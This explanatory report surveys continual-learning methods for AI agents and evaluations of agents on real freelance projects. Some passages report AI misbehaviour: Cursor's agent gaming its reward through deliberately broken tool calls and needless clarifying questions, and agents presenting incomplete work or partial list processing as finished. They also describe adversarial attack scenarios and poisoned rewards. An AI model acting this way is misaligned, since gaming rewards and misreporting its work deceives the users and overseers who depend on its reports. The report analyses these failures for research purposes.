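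### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues tried to confine each update to a tiny part of the model. They replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots. The model reads only a few slots for each token. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model reads it, and a value, which contributes to the output. Each update changes only the values of a few hundred slots.

The method has to find slots that matter for the new fact and little else. It borrows a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

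score(i) = (share of the batch's reads that go to slot i) × log[(N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1)]

Here N is the number of batches of general text used for comparison (1,000), and nᵢ is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot i. If the model reads a slot in all 1,000, perhaps because it helps with grammar, the logarithm is zero and the slot never changes. For a slot the model reads in only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6.

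Updating the 500 highest-scoring slots taught the model the facts about as well as the other methods did, and its NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11%. Part of the advantage came from using a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. When every method used the same optimizer, sparse memory still caused less forgetting.

The model needed its memory table from the start of training, which would rule out most existing models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models and again reports fast learning with little forgetting. Both papers mainly test the learning of facts, which an agent could also look up in a document. Lin and colleagues want to extend the method to skills such as coding, where looking things up helps less, but they did not test this.

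### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and choosing tool calls. They used many settings to compare versions that did equally well on the new task. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, hardly changed the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only with the loss of much of the model's earlier ability.

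The best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's behaviour on the new task had changed. The researchers measured this with the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π:

D(π₀‖π) = E[log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

The average is over inputs x from the new task and outputs y from the original model. This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. Evidently, a large change in the weights can be harmless if it hardly alters what the model does.

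A model that learns from its own attempts tends to change less than one that imitates examples. Suppose that, when a customer reports a leaking bottle, a shop's agent grants the refund in a friendly style 20% of the time, grants it in a formal style 10% of the time, and wrongly demands the bottle back 70% of the time. If both kinds of refund earn the reward, the nearest policy that always succeeds keeps their two-to-one ratio, at 67% friendly and 33% formal. The divergence of this new policy π from the old policy π₀, D(π‖π₀), is about 1.2. If all the shop's examples are formal, an agent that fully imitates them also stops using the friendly style, and the divergence is about 2.3.

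Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but often a business has only examples of good work. Self-distillation fine-tuning, the method of the 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues, makes it possible to train on the model's own outputs anyway. As in PBSD, a copy of the model with extra information in its context, here an expert's example c, evaluates the model's answer to a question x. Training then moves the model's token probabilities towards the copy's. The basic loss is

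L = E[log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, c)]

where y is the model's own answer. In a test of choosing tool calls, the model was right 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with one, so the copy had something to teach.

In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly with the new method, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98% and 80%. A model with the right article in its context scored 91% and 100% on the two sets of questions, so for facts the new method came close to a good document search but didn't match it.

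More important for an agent, one model learned three skills in turn through self-distillation and kept the earlier ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning damaged each skill when training moved on to the next. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation and did not fully prevent the loss of older abilities. It also depends on the model learning well from examples in its context. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. If that trend continues, it should work well on the leading models, but neither study tested models of that size.

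### Learning while the work is going on

Test-time training updates the weights as tasks arrive. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) describes methods that fine-tune a model on examples similar to the current input, or reinforce its promising solutions to one difficult problem. Most of these methods discard the changes afterwards, so they can help with a hard task but don't teach the agent anything lasting.

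Mirtaheri and colleagues kept the weight changes as their agent, which had 9 billion weights, worked through series of related tasks, such as repairing one code repository or correcting queries to one database. The agent attempted each task 16 times and was scored on those attempts before learning from them. It succeeded 28.8% of the time with no learning. Putting past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, and also adding GRPO updates raised it to 51.6%.

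The weight updates added only about two points, but they also changed how the agent worked. With old attempts in its context, the agent made fewer unnecessary look-ups but often failed to inspect the current task or check its work. GRPO partly restored those two habits, which a business would need from an unsupervised agent. But the training compared 16 attempts at the same task, and a refund desk can't handle the same customer's request 16 times.

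Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, removed that requirement. Their system, whose name stands for "continual learning as a service", stores each attempt with its reward, trains a LoRA addition on random samples from this store, and loads the result into the running model. The update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η Σᵢ ∇ℓ(τᵢ, θₖ, rᵢ)

where τᵢ is a stored attempt, rᵢ its reward and η the step size. Each attempt can contribute to as many as 50 updates, so some will come from an older version of the model. To correct for this, the objective ℓ uses ρ, the probability of a response under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it:

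ℓ = Σₜ min[ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ]

Suppose a response with a positive advantage A is now 1.5 times as likely as when the agent wrote it. If ε is 0.2, the formula caps ρ at 1.2, so training on that response no longer makes it more likely.

The test used 100 scenarios in which an attacking model tried to make an agent with 8 billion weights break rules in its instructions. The attacker could send up to three messages per scenario and adjusted its approach after each failure. A program checked whether the agent had followed the rules.

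| Method | Success on later, unseen scenarios | Points lost on earlier scenarios | Final success on all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past feedback in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (trains on the reward) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO (also learns to predict the reward) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

Self-distillation more than doubled the success rate after only 100 scenarios. The final 75.2% includes scenarios the agent had trained on, so the 61.2% better indicates how it would handle a new customer. The agent also had unusually helpful feedback. After a failure, the copy received text explaining that the message had been an attack and that the agent's instructions took priority. A real shop would learn this only if somebody investigated.

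The system was sensitive to its settings. REINFORCE++ did best when it reused attempts for up to 25 updates and collapsed at 50. The forgetting figures cover only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so they don't show whether the agent got worse at unrelated work.

Past experience in the context didn't help at all in the CLaaS test, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues found that it helped a great deal. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A database's organization stays the same from one query to the next, and old attempts show it well. The attack scenarios kept presenting new combinations of rules, and Fallah and colleagues also left the agent's earlier responses out of its context.

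Neither experiment let mistakes accumulate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a true test should give the agent one uninterrupted lifetime, without labels marking task changes or resets that erase the consequences of its actions.

### Should a deployed agent ever stop learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should learn indefinitely. Their argument applies when the world is too complex for the agent ever to find the best policy and a trustworthy reward is still available after release. A program that plays checkers perfectly can stop learning because the game is solved, but a refund agent faces new products and changing policies, and its own decisions may teach customers which excuses work.

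Their evidence includes Lyft, which used online reinforcement learning to match drivers with riders. Lyft's researchers attributed more than $30 million in additional annual revenue to the system. But the system wasn't a language model, and it learned from vast numbers of completed rides, whereas few office jobs produce so many clear outcomes.

The obvious alternative is to retrain the agent periodically. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can count as continual learning if the system decides when to retrain. They object to people making that decision because performance may decline until somebody notices. But none of their cases compares automatic updates with a well-run retraining schedule for the same language-model agent.

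How often to retrain depends on how quickly the agent becomes outdated and how much each update costs. Suppose its success rate falls by d points a day and an update costs c, measured in points of success for one day. With T days between updates, the average daily loss is

dT/2 + c/T

which is smallest when T = √(2c/d). If d is 0.1 and c is 5, the best interval is ten days. If the agent became outdated four times as fast, the interval would shrink to five days. The cost c includes testing and the risk of a bad update, so retraining once a month could be right for one business and far too slow for another.

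Critics of constant learning argue that developers can test a fixed agent thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed agent also becomes unsafe as the world changes. They are right, but a fixed agent's new failures come only from new circumstances, whereas an agent that keeps learning can also fail because of its latest update. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback version, so constant learning would still involve a good deal of supervision.

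### Commercial retraining at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already retrains models on its users' behaviour, though all its results are self-reported. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

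In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make one only if p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, if the number of requests was unchanged. The benefit was that they had fewer bad ones to reject.

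Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from real sessions, and they test each new version before release. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster.

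These gains are modest, and Cursor still relies heavily on simulated work. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the later Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor's updates also teach one shared model what users in general prefer, so they would not teach an agent the rules of a particular shop. The company says it is exploring versions for individual organizations.

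### Obstacles for an ordinary business

User behaviour is an ambiguous reward. Cursor originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both behaviours and changed the training. The second is particularly a problem for delegation, since the faulty reward had taught the agent to ask for help it didn't need.

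*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the text of a user's reply, instead of a score, to train the model. A copy of the model that can see the reply indicates what a better response would have been, and self-distillation trains the model towards it. On real conversations, this made the model better at following instructions, reportedly without harming other abilities. But a complaint may not mean the agent made a mistake, since a customer may complain just as bitterly when it was right to refuse a refund.

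Feedback also becomes scarcer as people supervise less. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect users to give agents on longer tasks feedback only every few hours, or less often. The researchers hope this feedback will be clearer, because users will judge a complete result. An agent whose work nobody checks would have to learn from automatic measures, which it might learn to exploit.

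Customer conversations contain names, addresses and payment details. A shop can delete a database record, but removing one person's details from a trained model is much harder, and a model that several shops share might reveal one shop's customer details to another. Dishonest customers could also poison the training by repeatedly making false claims and praising the agent whenever it pays them. CLaaS trains agents to resist manipulation in a conversation, but it relies on a trustworthy grader, and poisoning corrupts the reward. A shop that discovers the fraud can restore an earlier version of the model, but it loses everything useful the agent has learned since.

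Giving each customer a separate model would limit both problems. LoRA additions are small enough to store by the thousand, so testing is likely to cost more than storage. A provider that updated 1,000 customers' models every five hours would release 4,800 versions a day. Many customers would also have too little data for frequent updates. CLaaS succeeded with 100 scenarios, but each came with a reliable score.

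Small losses are hard to detect. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks, a developer needs about 1,800 test tasks per version to distinguish a two-point decline from chance. That test would miss a loss of a tenth of a point per update, but with an update every five hours, such losses would add up to more than three points in a week. The developer therefore has to compare each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as the one just before it, and keep adding tests as the agent's job changes.

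## Experiments that give a fixed model memory and skills

A shop that cannot afford to test a stream of retrained models can leave the weights alone and let its agent keep notes. The general formula for continual learning then reduces to an update of what the harness stores:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, Hₜ)

Here s is the stored state, which may include the prompt, memory files, skills and control code. H is the record of past tasks, attempts and results, and f is the procedure that turns this record into a new state, usually by having a language model read the record and write the changes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), of the Mila institute in Quebec and Google DeepMind, explain in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that such an update needs little compute and takes effect immediately, so a lesson from one customer can help with the next. Methods differ mainly in how much of the harness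 f may change.

### Notes, prompts and whole harnesses

The most cautious approach only adds notes. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, had an agent write notes after each task, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. At the refund desk, the supervisor's rule about leaking bottles could become one such note. Before a new task, the harness looks for relevant notes and puts them in the agent's instructions. To find them, it converts each task description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which represents roughly what the text is about. It then compares the list q for the new task with the list m for each past one:

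similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two tasks seem.

A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, so nobody has to tell the agent. The agent then writes down strategies from apparent successes and warnings from apparent failures. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, these notes raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Storing whole trajectories instead raised success rates by only 0.9 to 1.6 points. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may no longer make some of the mistakes recorded in the notes.

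*GEPA* (2025) describes a method that rewrites the prompt. A language model reads a sample of trajectories, explains what went wrong, and proposes new instructions, which GEPA then tests. GEPA keeps several versions of the prompt with different strengths and combines their lessons. Because the model reads error messages and tool results, it can learn more from an attempt than whether it passed. In the paper's main comparison, GEPA got better results than GRPO training that used 24,000 attempts.

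*Meta-Harness* (2026) gives f the most freedom. According to *HERO* (2026), which uses the method for comparison, a coding agent reads the source code, trajectories and scores of earlier harnesses and writes new ones. It can change the prompt, the memory, the sequence of model calls and the way the agent checks its work. At the refund desk, it could add code that blocks every refund until the customer has said yes. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness beat several other methods at classifying texts while using less context, but that it relies on a leading outside model to write the harness.

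### Four streams of changing work

Such results mostly come from one kind of task at a time, but a shop's work changes. Chen and colleagues therefore tested all three methods on changing streams of tasks, using Gemini 3.6 Flash for all of them. Each stream consists of blocks of 50 training tasks from a single group. After each task the agent learns only whether it passed, and nobody tells it when a new block begins. At the end of every block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks from every group in the stream, including groups the agent had not yet seen. They ran each test task eight times.

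The groups come from three benchmarks. In BIRD, the agent answers questions by querying a database, and in ScienceWorld it carries out simple experiments in a text simulation. The BFCL groups are multi-turn conversations from the Berkeley function-calling test. For each stream, the table shows accuracy at the end of the stream minus the original harness's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Stream | Blocks, in order | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
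|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Databases on motor racing, a programming forum and thrombosis | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | Incomplete user requests, then complete ones | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Domain | Science experiments, complete requests, racing database | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Compound | Forum database, racing database, incomplete requests, complete requests | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| Average | | +2.5 | +3.7 | +1.4 |

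These are small gains for 100 to 200 training tasks. The original harness averaged 62%, so even GEPA ended below 66%. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since the original harness, unchanged, scored 52.5% on the racing database in one stream and 50.7% in another.

The topic stream produced almost no learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues had found that past attempts greatly helped an agent with database tasks, but their model was much smaller and attempted each task 16 times. Gemini 3.6 Flash may have had less to gain from notes because it can inspect an unfamiliar database on its own.

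A final gain combines what the agent learned with what it lost. Let Bₖ be the original accuracy on group k. Plasticity is the gain on the group by the end of its own block, and stability counts the losses while the agent trains on other groups:

Pₖ = (accuracy at the end of block k) − Bₖ

Sₖ = −(Iₖ + Fₖ)

Iₖ is the average drop below Bₖ before the group's block begins, and Fₖ is the drop between the end of that block and the end of the stream. GEPA had the highest average plasticity, at 6.2 points, and the worst stability, at −4.3. ReasoningBank had a plasticity of 3.3 and a stability of −1.9, and Meta-Harness had 2.2 and −2.1.

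GEPA's gains and losses both come from applying its prompt to every task. After the two database blocks of the compound stream, the prompt included instructions to explore the data and test queries before answering. When user requests were incomplete, the agent then looked things up instead of asking for the missing detail, and its accuracy fell 6.8 points below the original harness's. When GEPA later trained on those requests, it condensed seven sections of database advice into one, and a four-point gain on the racing database disappeared. In the domain stream, however, GEPA added new sections, kept the old ones and showed no forgetting. The loss on the racing database therefore came from how the model edited the prompt, which did not reliably preserve earlier advice.

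Meta-Harness accepts a change only if it improves accuracy on validation tasks from the current block. It rejected at least half of its proposed changes in the topic and workflow streams, so it had little to forget. When Chen and colleagues removed this check, stability in the workflow stream fell from −0.5 to −5.5.

Mixing old and new tasks, the oldest remedy for forgetting when a model's weights are trained, did not reliably help either. The researchers shuffled the four groups of the compound stream together, so the agent kept seeing tasks from all of them. GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9 because the groups now had to share the space in one prompt. Meta-Harness's gain rose slightly, from 0.8 to 1.9 points.

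### An agent that learns to ask, then stops

In the workflow stream, the functions and the style of the requests stay the same, but the right behaviour changes. The first 50 requests leave out a detail that a function needs, so the agent should ask for it. The next 50 include every detail, and the test penalizes unnecessary questions. At the refund desk, the first 50 customers wouldn't say which item they want to return, and the next 50 would.

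GEPA learned the first lesson and then lost most of it:

| When tested | Agent asks about the missing detail | Gain on incomplete requests | Gain on complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 4–6% of attempts | – | – |
| After 50 incomplete requests | 29.8% | +15.5 points | about +1 point |
| After 50 complete requests | 11.2% | +2.5 points | +6.5 points |

A single rule, to ask only when a necessary detail is missing, would have worked in both blocks. But nothing was missing in the second block, so an agent that never asked scored as well as one that asked only when necessary. Keeping the condition about missing details therefore didn't raise scores, and GEPA rewrote the instructions to tell the agent to call functions directly.

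ReasoningBank lost 8.0 of the 12.5 points it had gained on incomplete requests, even though it deleted nothing. By the end of the stream, the agent retrieved a note from the other block for 52% of these requests, which encouraged it to act at once. The embeddings did not separate the two kinds of request. On average, an incomplete request had a similarity of 0.837 to the nearest other incomplete request and 0.840 to the nearest complete one. A stricter similarity threshold would not have helped, because the important difference was a missing detail.

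Meta-Harness kept its gain on incomplete requests in this stream but finished two points below the original harness on complete ones. In the compound stream it learned to ask in 60.8% of attempts. One accepted edit then overwrote the advice in its prompt, memory and skill files, and the rate fell to 8.5%. The validation check did not prevent this because it used only current tasks.

To work alone, an agent must be able to ask questions at the right moment, among other things. These agents could learn to do this more often from a pass-or-fail score, but they could not be relied on to keep doing it when the work changed.

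### The Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on work closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders", each with five linked assignments for one role, and an agent must pass each assignment to receive the next. In one ladder, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the fixes in the newer version, uses the list to explain a faulty counter, and adapts one fix to the old design. It then prepares the patched design for a security review and writes error notices for customers who own earlier chips.

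A separate agent grades each assignment against a rubric of about 27 criteria, and work that misses any criterion fails. The model's weights stay frozen, but the harness keeps its memories and skills through all 120 ladders. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, first with one submission allowed per assignment. In a second setup, the agent learned which rubric category it had failed and could revise once.

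Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code did best. It passed 42.2% of assignments with one submission and 47.7% with a revision. With the revision, it finished 28 ladders (23.3%). The median gain from feedback and revision was 5.3 points. Assignments that an agent never reached count as failures, so its overall pass rate is lower than its pass rate on the assignments it saw. With a revision, Claude Opus 5 passed 85.8% of the first assignments.

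Grading errors may also lower the scores. The grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria. If every disagreement were a criterion wrongly marked as failed, and these errors fell at random, a perfect submission with 27 criteria would pass only about 42% of the time. The real effect must be much smaller, because Claude Opus 5 passed 79% of first assignments with a single submission.

These scores do not separate learning from existing ability. A capable agent could pass many assignments without remembering anything, especially since its earlier files and application records remain available within a ladder. The gain from revision includes the benefit of a second try and mostly reflects feedback on the current assignment, which an agent can use without storing anything for later.

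Pass rates do rise along the ladder. With a revision, the typical system passed 55% of the second assignments it reached and 80% of the fifth. Selection alone could produce this rise, even without learning. Suppose an agent that never learns has a 90% chance of passing each assignment in half of the ladders and a 30% chance in the rest. It will pass 75% of the second assignments it reaches and 89% of the fifth, because by then nearly all the remaining ladders are easy ones.

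Runs without memory would settle the question, but none of the 17 systems was tested that way. The *Continual Learning Exam* proposes the right comparison, which is to reset the harness before each ladder and keep everything else the same. Agents can also start partway up a ladder with the earlier files in place, so researchers could run a finer test, comparing an agent that had done the first four assignments with one that had only received their results.

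The closest evidence is a comparison of two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, each run with the same six models. With a revision, systems using Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of assignments on average, compared with 16.8% for those using OpenClaw. The harness clearly matters, but these two may differ in much more than memory, and Hermes-Agent used 1.9 times as many tokens.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

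*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) did include agents without memory, and found larger gains. The agents were tested on τ-bench's 97 banking tasks, whose rules are spread over about 700 documents. All the agents could search these documents, and some could also search a store of notes that started empty.

The researchers ran all 97 tasks once, then repeated the set three times. After each conversation, an agent with memory wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one version, the agent knew only whether the final database was correct. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

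| Model | Feedback stored in memory | Average success over four rounds | Tasks solved in round 1 | Tasks solved in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 6 | no upward trend |
| Mistral Large | Verdict only | 10.3% | 5 | 14 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and corrections | 17.0% | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 22 | no upward trend |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and corrections | 39.7% | 26 | 48 |

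Corrections helped more than verdicts because they show what to do. The agent can use a verdict to avoid an approach that failed, but it still has to find a better one. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and five with verdicts.

The measure pass^4 counts only tasks that an agent solves in all four rounds, so it gives no credit for learning to solve a task after failing it in the first. All three versions of Mistral Large scored 3.1%. Tablan and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent that solved a task in one round solved it again in the next. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 83% of the time but Mistral Large only 65%, so having a rule in memory did not guarantee that the weaker model would apply it.

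The conditions were unusually favorable, since the same tasks came back, the verdicts were always right, and the corrections contained the whole answer. Each version ran only once, and the researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. They argue that the agents did more than look up stored answers, since the simulated customer behaved a little differently each time and the agent had to recognize the situation. That is fair, but the experiment still tested familiar cases. Even under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 49 of the 97 tasks in the fourth round, after receiving the correct actions for every earlier failure.

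### Keeping each skill with its own kind of task

The harness could show the agent a lesson only on the tasks it came from, if the lesson does harm elsewhere. Cheng, Du and colleagues tried this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (2026), using nine families of generated code-repair tasks, such as fixing range-boundary errors or ordering errors. After each round, a model proposed a "skill", advice of at most 360 characters. The harness stored the skill only if it improved test results on the current family and did not seem to harm results on families the agent had already met.

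In the first experiment, the agent accepted a rule about boundary errors in all eight streams. With the rule in every prompt, the score on boundary tasks rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score on another family of tasks fell by 0.46, and scores on three more families also fell. The check had missed the damage because those families had not appeared yet. Averaged over the stream, the agent scored 0.713, compared with 0.775 for an agent that learned nothing. When the researchers changed only where the rule applied, limiting it to boundary tasks, the average rose to 0.816.

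The benefit persisted in 27 more streams, where the families came in random order and the agent could collect several skills. Final test scores were 0.764 without learning, 0.743 with shared skills and 0.862 with separate skills.

This arrangement depends on knowing which family a task belongs to, and the researchers supplied that label. When a trained classifier chose the family instead, the average score over the stream fell from 0.848 to 0.810. Deliberately giving the agent the wrong skill lowered the final test score to 0.686, which is worse than no skill at all. If the classifier picks the right family with probability p, separate skills are worth having when

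0.862p + 0.686(1 − p) > 0.764

or when p is above about 44%. That is a low bar for nine distinct families, but it may be hard to clear when tasks look alike. Labels such as "refund" or "exchange" would not have rescued the agents in the workflow stream. They would have needed a label for whether a request was complete, and that was the judgement they were supposed to learn.

A stronger model also had less to gain. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 0.909 without learning and 0.914 with separate skills, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

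### Which kinds of learning stored text supports

Stored text works best for a rule, such as the shop's policy on leaking bottles, that fits in a sentence and applies to a situation the agent can recognize. Once someone has supplied the right answer, current agents can often use it when a similar case comes up.

Such rules can also remain useful after a change of model. Tablan and colleagues gave each of their models the notes that the other had written. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, compared with the 17.0% it averaged while building its own. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with notes from Mistral Large, a much weaker model. A business that switches models would lose a trained LoRA addition, which fits only one model, but could keep its notes.

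There is less evidence that notes help with unfamiliar work. By the end of the first round, the banking agents had notes from nearly all the other tasks, yet any improvement in that round could be due to chance. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The web-browsing gains in ReasoningBank are more encouraging because those agents had to apply lessons from earlier tasks to later ones. However, the models were weaker and the tasks were on a few familiar sites.

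It is also unclear whether an agent can refine a skill through practice. In the 27 code-repair streams with randomly ordered families, agents returned 17 times to a family for which they already had a skill, but never produced a revision that passed the checks. The checks may have been too strict. With looser checks, the final score rose from 0.862 to 0.953, although 11 of the 287 accepted changes immediately made the agent worse.

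Stored text is least dependable where similar requests call for different actions, because a new lesson can displace an old one that is still correct. Someone then has to notice and restore the old lesson. The best results also relied on outside corrections. At a real refund desk, a person would have to investigate each failure to provide them, though notes can spare that person from repeating the same correction.

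## Trials of agents on whole professional assignments

Researchers wrote most of the tasks in the tests so far and the rules for scoring them. A freelancer's client cares only whether the finished work is worth paying for. Several recent trials apply that standard, or a similar one, to agents given a whole assignment.

### Freelance projects and a reasonable client

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them freelancers on the platform Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, developed the index with the data company Scale AI. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median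 of $200.

The agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and each decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that a majority of the evaluators accept. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a design could satisfy its rubric and still look unprofessional.

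The evaluators reportedly agreed 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly everything, so chance alone could produce similar agreement. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers also audited every piece of work marked as successful, which protects against false acceptances better than a high agreement rate does.

An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, but the evaluators had the professional's version to compare the work with. A client without that comparison may need longer or miss more.

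### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

The best agent at the launch in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Those six were cheaper than average, and brought in only 1.2% of the total value. The record has since risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
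| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports the latest results, from the leaderboard of 10 November. The top score was 41%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about six points either way, so chance in the selection of projects doesn't explain the lead.

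A judgement based on these scores can go out of date within weeks. In June, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) presented the index to personnel managers as a new Scale AI test of professional standards. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who leads security and policy research at Scale AI, told Dunham that scores had stayed below 5% after six months. She said agents could complete parts of a project but could not reliably complete all of it, and advised companies to use them as assistants whose work a person reviews. The highest score nearly quadrupled the following month. Her advice still made sense, because the new top-scoring agent failed more than four projects in five.

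Better models account for only part of the rise, because the harness and the budget changed too. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticizes the first one's work. Running the 2025 models in this set-up would show how much the harness contributed, but the center has not published such a run.

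If Claude Fable 5 had used its full budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing, compared with the average of $633 that the professionals charged. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished under the limit, but a client would also have had to check six pieces of work for every one worth keeping.

### Why evaluators rejected the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations of the launch agents. A piece of work could have several faults.

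| Fault | Share of agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between views |

Unusable files are the clearest case of unreliable tool use. An agent that can't use the client's software may never find out that the file it made is broken. Inconsistent views of the same house also come largely from tools. An architect builds one 3D model and renders it from several sides, so the views match, but an agent that makes each view separately with an image generator can get a slightly different house each time.

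Poor tools may also explain why an agent can't make an eight-minute video, but they don't explain why it submits an eight-second one as finished work, since software can measure a video's length. Agents in AutomationBench likewise reported success after processing only part of a list. Training is a more likely cause of this behavior, because an agent would act this way if it had been rewarded for finishing but seldom for checking its work or admitting failure.

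None of the three obstacles explains poor-quality work well. An agent can use a drawing program correctly and still not see that the result looks amateurish. Mazeika and colleagues link many failures to weak audiovisual abilities, which leave agents unable to check and correct their own work in architecture, games and web design. More reinforcement learning might help, but it would require scoring the designs, and automatic scoring of such work is poor.

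These percentages describe agents from 2025, and the mix of faults has probably changed. In July, Claude Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring with a different stone. The Center for AI Safety considered the design much better than earlier attempts but still not of professional quality, because the prongs holding the stone were crude. In November, according to Welingelichte Kringen, agents did best at sound, images, reports and collecting data. They still had the most trouble with projects whose files must be consistent, such as a 3D house that has to look right from every side.

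### Agents as critics and judges

If agents could check each other's work, people would have less checking to do. In the July set-up, a critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then revises until the work passes or the money runs out. The center says this improves results but gives no figure.

The center also built an automatic judge to replace the human evaluators. It set the judge's threshold so that the overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to newer ones:

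| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

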